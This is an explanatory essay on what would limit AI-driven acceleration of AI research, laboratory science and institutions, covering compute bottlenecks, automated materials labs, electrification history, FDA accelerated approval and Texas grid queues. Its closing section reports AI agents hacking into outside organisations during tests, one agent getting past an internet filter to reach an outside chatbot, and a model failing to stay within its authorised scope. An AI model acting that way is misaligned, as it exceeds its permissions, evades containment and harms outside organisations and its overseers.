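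AI will probably help most where a program can check the result with little computation, such as making an existing model run faster. Finding a better model design is harder because testing each design takes a training run. METR has early evidence on how quickly the easy gains run out. It had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People cost more at the start, roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and better agents or a different task could give different results.

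### More capable AI or cheaper AI?

Most models of AI improving AI assume that enough mediocre AI researchers could replace an excellent one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption and divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much of that work it does per unit of computing.

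Acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks it couldn't do would hold back the rest, as weak links do in an economy. If it only became more capable, the company would have to spread the same chips, and so the same amount of AI labour, over more tasks.

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for capability and efficiency, both of which must exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion. For capability, he combines the growth in METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people, and gets 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, he gets 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Across 200,000 simulations with different inputs, both returns exceed 1 in 49%, and efficiency is the tighter limit in 80%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose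 the input ranges to cover the published estimates.

The efficiency return is low enough that a small change in method matters. Tadepalli divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in research staff alone, which credits staff with progress that may also have needed more experimental compute. Dividing instead by Ho and Whitfill's figures for the combined growth of staff and computing lowers the return from 1.07 to about 0.8.

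He acknowledges that his model also leaves out experimental compute as a limit. So even if the model showed clearly that AI could supply enough thinking, it would not show whether companies could test the ideas.

### Training runs and data

Large training runs can take three months or more. In the 17-month forecast, the ninth doubling of software quality would take only about 15 days, so AI researchers would be making discoveries much faster than developers could train new models to use them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting shorter. A tenfold gain in efficiency could cut a 90-day run to nine days. But the nine-day run would only match the old model's capability, and the developer would have to give up some or all of the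 time saved to train a better one.

Developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly after its main training run, which takes less time than training a new one, but nobody knows how far this can go. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many researchers are available, and the formulas behind r leave this out. Ho and Whitfill point out that under these formulas an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress almost at once, when in reality even infinitely many copies of the best researcher would have to wait for experiments to finish.

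Data could also slow the loop. If most apparent software progress really comes from better training data, AI researchers would need a continuing supply of it, which Ho and Whitfill say would make an explosion less likely. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering web text to give only a one-time gain, so more would have to come from the checkable tasks used later in training. AI research suits such tasks because an agent can change a program, run it and quickly see whether it improved. Fields with slower feedback would benefit less, so the loop could make AI much better at AI research while its other abilities improved at closer to the usual pace.

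### What would settle the question?

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and now need experiments. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of computing power, and testing whether ideas that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Company records could also show how large an experiment had to be before developers adopted the idea it tested.

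| Measurement | Result if computing is a tight limit | Result if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements found by teams with different computing budgets | Teams with less computing find far fewer | They find nearly as many |
| Ranking of ideas in small and large training runs | The ranking changes with size | The ranking stays the same |
| Size of the experiments behind adopted ideas | It grows as fast as training runs | It stays small as training runs grow |

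The third measurement would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two answers. If the experiments behind adopted ideas grew as fast as training runs, near-frontier experiments would be the right input, and σ would probably be close to zero.

Cunningham and colleagues want to measure the strength of the loop with a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. They also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no data on the last. Tadepalli gives priority to measuring how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. His sources put that rate between about 9% a year and 3.2-fold a year, and knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model about whether both conditions hold.

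Outsiders could run the small experiments, but testing whether an idea still works at the largest scale takes the computing power of a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring those companies to report how much computing, data and training time are slowing their research.

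## If AI did all the thinking in the laboratory sciences, what would set the pace?

An experiment in AI research is a computer program, so faster chips or better code can speed it up, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow and a chemist has to wait for a furnace. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked how much such waits would matter if AI systems were smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields. He imagined millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and able to direct laboratory equipment. He wanted to know what would limit progress once intelligence was plentiful, in the way that a shortage of planes limits an air force with plenty of pilots.

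He named five limits and suggested ways round most of them.

| Limit | Example | Possible way round |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed | Experiments on cells that replace experiments on animals |
| Missing data | Physicists have too little accelerator data to choose between their theories | A bigger accelerator, built sooner |
| Inherent complexity | The motion of three bodies orbiting one another is chaotic | Better measuring tools in biology, but very little for chaos |
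| Human constraints | Laws on clinical trials | A better trial system, or less need for trials |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around them. He guesses that in biology, powerful AI would produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration.

The guess rests on the claim that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, arguably drives more than half of progress in biology. Amodei thinks a larger supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A few scientists make most of them, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments. Some could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system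 of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Researchers worked out what CRISPR does for bacteria only in the 2000s, partly by matching its DNA to virus sequences that had accumulated in databases. Even a cleverer biologist in 1990 would have lacked most of those sequences. Scientists who make several major discoveries may also have better equipment as well as more skill.

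### Experiments side by side and in sequence

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to it delivering 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. The two views are compatible if AI can't shorten the wait for the first results but can pursue a huge number of projects at once. How much running projects in parallel can make up for the wait depends on how experiments build on one another.

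Suppose a biologist wants a recipe for turning stem cells into liver tissue. The recipe has five steps with ten options each, and every test takes two weeks. The best option at each step depends on the earlier ones, so settling the steps in order takes the fewest tests. But the biologist can save time by testing combinations of steps together.

| Steps tested together | Rounds | Weeks | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
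| One at a time | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Two, then two, then one | 3 | 6 | 210 |
| Three, then two | 2 | 4 | 1,100 |
| All five | 1 | 2 | 100,000 |

Cutting the project from ten weeks to two takes 2,000 times as many tests. Good judgement can save the same time with far fewer. If an AI system could correctly rule out seven of the ten options at every step, only 243 combinations would remain, and a laboratory could test them all in one round. More thinking can therefore save time even when every test takes as long as before, but it can't get the project below two weeks.

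For some questions, a single round of experiments takes years. A study of whether a drug extends the lives of mice can last two or three years, because that is how long mice live. Using ten times as many mice would make the result more precise but would barely shorten the study. Similar studies in people would take decades, even with unlimited volunteers. Amodei suggests looking for biomarkers, measurements that reveal early whether a treatment is slowing ageing. But to check that a biomarker is reliable, researchers have to follow some animals or people until they age. By Amdahl's law, a project can become ten times faster only if such waits took up no more than a tenth of its original length.

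### Conjecture machines

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes a similar point about the present. AI agents produce abundant ideas fairly cheaply, while tests remain slow and expensive, so "for much of science" the laboratory sets the pace. Two months earlier, announcing the latest results from its Co-Scientist system, Google DeepMind (2026) had called the search for ideas a significant bottleneck. Both can be true, because a scientist may have plenty of ideas and still not know which one deserves years of work.

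Co-Scientist runs several AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) report that, on average across 203 research goals, the ratings of its hypotheses kept rising the longer it worked, but those ratings came from the system's own tournaments. The paper's laboratory tests cover three biomedical problems.

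One of the three came from José Penadés's team at Imperial College London, which studies pieces of DNA that move between bacteria inside virus shells. One kind makes its own shells and has spread through many species. This was puzzling because a shell needs a tail to inject its DNA, and any one virus's tail fits only a narrow range of bacteria. The team spent most of a decade on the problem before He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) showed that the shells pick up tails from the viruses of unrelated species. Before publishing, the team put the question to Co-Scientist, which returned five hypotheses within two days and ranked the correct one first.

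New Scientist reported in *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* (2025) that the system had the team's own 2023 paper, which said that these pieces of DNA steal tails. At that time the team thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, and later discovered that it also uses loose tails outside the cell. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said. Other AI systems he tried missed the answer, some even when given a paper describing it.

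Google DeepMind says the idea would have saved the team years. The team would still have had to test it, so the number of years saved depends on how much of the decade the team spent finding the idea rather than proving it. The other four hypotheses would also have needed attention, and some opened new lines of research, according to *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025).

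In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs to treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Co-Scientist suggested three types of protein to target, and Peltz chose two others after reading the literature. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested drugs against all five in organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, but drugs against Peltz's two did not. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer.

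With so few targets, luck could explain the difference. If only two of the five targets work and the AI picks three at random, it will pick both working ones 30% of the time. The idea wasn't entirely new either. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that all the drugs were well established as treatments for scarring, and Guan and colleagues cite earlier experiments with vorinostat in rodents. They also added the drugs at the same time as the chemical that causes scarring, so the main result concerns prevention, while many patients need treatment for scars they already have.

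Cases like these show that an AI system can produce a hypothesis worth testing, but not how often it does so, and that rate determines how much laboratory time it saves. To measure the rate, a laboratory would have to test every hypothesis on a list fixed in advance and publish the failures. Materials scientists have come closer to doing this than biologists.

### Hundreds of thousands of predicted crystals

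In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, an AI system, had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. A crystal counts as stable here if calculations indicate that it would not lower its energy by splitting into other compounds of the same elements. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recounts that the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

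On the same day, researchers in Berkeley published results from the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. Software proposes the recipes, identifies the products and suggests another recipe if the target is not among them. The researchers reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. They had taken the targets from a public database of predictions and cross-checked them against a similar one from Google DeepMind.

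Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that these critics thought that about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. In a disordered crystal, two elements share the same positions more or less at random, instead of each having its own. Ordered and disordered versions can produce similar X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's software hadn't allowed for disorder.

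*Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues), published by the A-Lab's researchers in 2026, revised the count to 36 compounds from 57 targets, explained that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's prediction software, and counted partly disordered versions as successes. The robots had therefore made most of the compounds they attempted, which is impressive for automated chemistry, but the claim that they had discovered dozens of materials no longer held.

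Di Gianluca and colleagues, at the University of Florida, set a stricter standard. They took 34 predicted compounds from public databases and tried to make them by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc, which is cheap and quick. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered crystal formed and no one had reported it before. Three compounds passed, ten others came out disordered, and most of the rest split into several compounds or formed an already known crystal. The paper also reviews earlier attempts, which had very mixed results.

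| Compounds attempted | Targets | Formed | What counted as forming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-studied chemical family | 16 | 15 | Predicted ordered crystal, not reported before |
| Sulfides and selenides | 15 | 0 | Predicted compound |
| The A-Lab's corrected count | 57 | 36 | Included partly disordered versions |
| Another set from databases | 16 | 7 | Six of the seven had been reported before |
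| The Florida set | 34 | 3 | Predicted ordered crystal, not reported before |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different methods and standards. A compound that fails to form in an electric arc might form in a slower process. *Beyond Structure* (2026) cites an even lower figure, that chemists have made only 2% of more than 50,000 predicted compounds. But that figure doesn't separate predictions that failed from ones nobody tried.

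### What automated laboratories can do

The A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result guides the next choice. *Materials Informatics* (2026) describes another, Polybot, which makes polymers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. These laboratories suit work that a robot can repeat with small variations and measure quickly. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) reports that they have worked well for improving thin films, but that work involving high temperatures, complicated processing or multi-step manufacturing remains hard to automate at scale.

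The A-Lab attempted about 3.4 targets a day. At that pace, a single laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt all of GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals. A hundred laboratories would need about three years, because no attempt has to wait for another. Testing predicted crystals therefore depends mostly on money, and on whether enough of them would be useful to justify the expense. Google DeepMind calls automated laboratories expensive and still early in development. It notes that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network, and that Britain already has an £81 million Materials Innovation Factory.

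*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) says that predictions now outnumber syntheses by orders of magnitude, and that automation has not considerably changed the overall rate at which researchers discover and make materials. More robots of the same kind would not necessarily help, because a new compound may need a method that they can't perform.

In biology, robots can work through the night and handle thousands of samples, but an experiment can go only as fast as its samples develop. For the liver organoids, Guan and colleagues spent ten days growing stem cells into early liver cells, added the drugs on day 13, and measured the scarring between day 17 and day 31. A larger automated laboratory could test thousands of drugs in the same month, but a second round based on the first round's results would take another month.

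### Four ways round the limit

Choosing experiments better helps wherever tests are expensive. The team that made 15 of its 16 targets had searched a single chemical family whose behaviour chemists understand well. The Florida results suggest that a simple filter could help too. An existing program estimates how likely a compound is to be disordered from its formula alone, and it had given nine of the ten disordered compounds a probability above 50%. Skipping every target above that level would have avoided at least 14 of the 34 attempts and kept all three successes, raising the success rate from 9% to about 15%. This calculation uses known results, so the filter still needs testing on new compounds. Choosing well also depends on earlier experiments. The team whose 15 sulfides and selenides all failed had used a similar approach to the team that made 15 of 16, but in chemical systems where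 nobody had yet made such a compound.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Two of the Florida compounds, one made of titanium, platinum and silicon and the other of zirconium, platinum and silicon, had exactly the structure predicted in every database that listed them. But for the third, made of gadolinium, platinum and germanium, the databases gave different structures, and it took an X-ray measurement to determine which was right. The calculations behind these predictions normally describe a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, and they don't predict which compounds will form first in a hot furnace. Simulating a liver would be far harder, because biologists don't know all the rules the program would have to follow.

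Existing data is often the easiest source of answers. An AI system answered Penadés's question with a hypothesis drawn from published work, although experiments were still needed to find out that it was true. A more thorough search of old papers would have helped the Florida team, which learned only after making its samples that others had already reported three of the compounds and that a 1974 study had listed the composition of a fourth. One of the three was in the standard catalogue of known crystals, but the database the team used labelled it "theoretical". Searches can't recover details that nobody wrote down, and *Human and LLM Collaboration* notes that published recipes often omit details that decide whether a synthesis works.

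New instruments can do more than the other three, because they can shorten the test or make its results more reliable, and Amodei puts most of his hope for biology in them. The liver organoids are a modest example. Their collagen-producing cells glow, so Guan and colleagues could watch scarring develop in living human tissue and check for poisoning at the same time. They blame the lack of treatments mainly on poor earlier models, because scarring in animals may work differently and many drugs that looked promising in those models failed in trials. But the organoids lack immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases. Clinical trials of drugs chosen with organoids will be needed to show whether they predict patients' results better than mice do.

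## When are institutions the limit, and what is lost by relaxing them?

A laboratory needs funding before it can test a drug on organoids, and an ethics committee has to approve the trial before doctors can give the drug to patients. Blekhman puts the wait for a biomedical grant at 12 to 18 months from application to award, and most applicants also spend years revising and resubmitting. AI can help a scientist write the application faster, but the funder still takes as long to answer.

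An institution can slow work because it has too few people, because its rules require a step or a wait, or because its members still work in ways that suited an older tool. Suppose a permit takes 100 days: 60 in a queue, 10 with a reviewer and 30 in a fixed period for objections. If the agency hires enough reviewers to clear the queue, the permit takes 40 days, but more hiring would not shorten the objection period. Abolishing that period would save 30 days, but so would inviting objections while the application is still in the queue, and nobody would lose the chance to object.

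Getting approval early can have a similar effect. Capable, a San Francisco start-up, says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman points out that it did this by building its own animal laboratory, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. The company still needed approval, but it no longer had to wait for it during each project.

Habits and rewards are harder to change, because somebody first has to work out what should replace them. cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* cites a study in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, while the range of topics that scientists studied narrowed by 4.6%. Successful scientists may have taken up AI sooner, which would explain part of the difference in papers and citations. But if funders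 reward papers and citations, scientists have good reason to use AI on questions that already have plenty of data, and hiring more grant reviewers would not change that incentive.

### Forty years from dynamo to productivity

Factory electrification is the standard example of slow adjustment to a new tool. The economic historian Paul David (1990) used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove factory machinery around 1900 and took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. David noted that 1900 was as long after Edison's light bulb and power stations as 1990 was after Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor.

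*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains why the first electric motors changed factories so little. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, which all turned from morning to night even if only one machine was in use. Early adopters replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, the belts and the layout of the machines.

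Using several motors, each driving a group of machines, typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel for power was only about 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost, so even the largest of these savings came to 0.75% of that cost.

The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes where the shafts had been, and move one machine without stopping the others. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports from manufacturers, who estimated that their output had often risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The gain they estimated is dozens of times larger than the saving on fuel. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

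If engineers knew this by 1901, ignorance can't have been the main cause of the later delay. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of it to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914, when large regional utilities took over from small plants. In the 1920s, companies invested heavily in new factories, many of them single-storey, where materials could move in a line from one machine to the next. Manufacturing productivity (output relative to labour and capital) had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

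Electricity wasn't the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers chose workers more carefully and kept them longer. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, uses David and Wright's estimates to credit individual motors with 2.4 percentage points of the 5.3% annual growth in the 1920s. The forty-year delay therefore came from slow organisational change, expensive power, and buildings that took decades to wear out.

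### Was the computer like the dynamo?

Some critics of David's comparison of computers with electricity focus on prices. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, calculates that computing power became more than 2,000 times cheaper in its first 45 years or so, whereas the price of electricity began to fall only in its fourth decade. As a result, water mills kept running long after electricity arrived, but mechanical calculators soon disappeared. Triplett concludes that the history of electricity is a poor guide to how computers spread. The economist Daniel Sichel's estimates are more alike, with the price of computer services falling by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993 and the price of electric power by 7.0% a year between 1899 and 1948. But the electricity estimate covers a period extending well beyond the early decades Triplett had in mind.

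Crafts questions whether computers were slow to raise growth. He estimates that computers and related technology added about 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth before the mid-1990s, roughly twice what electricity had added before 1919. He thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected more so soon. *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000) suggests that the benefits might stay modest partly because, as computing gets cheaper, people use the extra power for less important things.

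AI resembles the computer more than the dynamo in these respects. A company can rent AI by the month and use it in its existing buildings. That removes two causes of the long delay in electrification, but companies still have to reorganise work. Forty years is therefore probably too long an estimate for AI, though the history doesn't show by how much.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI's largest economic effects will take decades. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products from them and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. However fast the methods improved, people would still have to build applications, find out where those applications fail and change their own ways of working.

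Safety limits progress where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis.

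Elsewhere, they expect habits to determine how quickly AI is adopted. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so AI developers may have to learn what works separately in each industry, or even each company. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradual testing on roads, while the game-playing program AlphaZero learned within hours by playing against itself.

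The working-hours figure is old for such a fast-moving technology, and it dates from when people had only begun to use chatbots. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that organisations adapt slowly, especially where safety is at stake, but thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's effects. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reply in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals such as doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to adapt. This kind of adoption can be very fast, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without any change to how the hospital is organised, just as factories could install new motors without changing their layout.

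Competition could speed up the redesign. A new company can organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from older rivals, so an industry may change faster than its older companies do. Competition could also push companies to skip safety checks. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that races to cut safety have been common, in meatpacking and aviation for example, and that regulation ended them by making companies pay for their own accidents. They add that Waymo, a cautious self-driving car company, did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. But that example covers only a few companies in an industry whose accidents are easy to see, and their argument is weaker where harm is hard to trace or falls on another country. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

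AI might also do the adapting itself. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, a forum post, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI, and asks what would be normal about that. An AI system that could run a company could presumably also reorganise one, and learn its unwritten rules by working there. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people in control because poorly supervised AI would make too many expensive mistakes. The dispute therefore depends largely on how reliable AI becomes and whether people can demonstrate that reliability, since the safety limit will remain if they can't.

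### The value of a check

Removing an institutional limit may also remove a protection. A waiting period, unlike the time cells take to grow, may exist to catch mistakes. Institutional limits look like the easiest ones to remove because a legislature can abolish a waiting period overnight but can't make cells grow faster.

AI can make the same review more valuable but also harder to put up with. Suppose 5% of proposals are faulty and a review catches 80% of those. It catches 4 bad proposals in every 100, so it is worthwhile if one bad proposal does more than 25 times as much harm as delaying one proposal. If AI makes proposals so easy to write that 20% are faulty, the review catches 16 in every 100, and a bad proposal needs to do only about six times as much harm as a delay. But more proposals also mean a longer queue, so each delay does more harm.

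Since 1992, the FDA has relaxed its evidence requirements for some drugs for serious diseases through accelerated approval. It approves these drugs on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. Imatinib reached leukaemia patients this way in 2001, and later trials confirmed its large benefit. But early evidence doesn't always predict whether a drug will help patients, so some drugs approved this way turn out not to work.

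In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 29 had regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were unresolved. For the latest approvals in the group, regular approval and withdrawal each took about 3.6 years.

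If that 3.6-year wait applied to all of them, early approval gave patients about 104 years of extra access, added up across drugs, to the 29 that later won regular approval, and 36 years to the 10 that companies withdrew. Those figures favour the programme, but they count regular approval as success, and the FDA often granted it on another indirect measure, such as the time before a tumour grows. Only 20 of the 46 drugs had been shown to help patients live longer or better. If only those 20 count as successes, patients got 72 years of earlier access to drugs with a proven benefit and 94 years to drugs without one, though some of the second group may yet prove useful.

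Both counts give a drug with a million users the same weight as one with a thousand. They may also overstate the time saved, because once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry a trial and patients have less reason to join it.

Withdrawing a drug can be slow too. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. In 2019 a large trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants early approval. This requirement keeps most of the time that early approval saves and shortens the wait to find out whether the drug works.

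### Grid connections in Texas

In 2026 Texas paused approvals of grid connections for data centres. Before a large user can connect, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, must study whether the power lines and power stations can supply it. By the end of 2025, large users had asked for more than 200 gigawatts, mostly for data centres, while Texas's record demand was about 85 gigawatts. Developers often apply for more sites than they intend to build, so this total overstates what they need.

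ERCOT had been studying requests one at a time, a method designed for far fewer requests. Each approval changes how much capacity is left for the next project, so one large new request can force engineers to repeat earlier studies. Extra staff would help only partly, because they would still repeat many calculations. ERCOT therefore planned to study requests in batches. A pause delays every project in the queue, but it could shorten the total wait if engineers use the time to change the method.

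The approval process is an institutional limit that partly reflects a physical one. If every request were approved at once, developers would still have to wait for the power stations, transformers and lines needed to supply 200 gigawatts. If too many connected before these were built, other customers could face blackouts.

### When AI companies stopped their own work

OpenAI and Anthropic had the chips, staff and money to continue when they paused some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations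 during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Such a pause has little direct effect on progress if it is short. Chan and colleagues estimate that software quality has recently doubled every four and a half months. At that pace, two weeks without any progress would lose about a tenth of a doubling. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so it probably lost less.

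OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

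The second incident came less than a month after the large training run restarted, which suggests that the first round of fixes was incomplete. OpenAI could have kept training in September, and probably released the new model in October, by accepting more risk. To do so safely, it needed agents that stay within their instructions, barriers that contain them when they don't, and tests that could show both work, and more chips would not have provided these. A fixed waiting period is a poor substitute, because two weeks may be too long for a simple repair and far too short for a fault that nobody understands.
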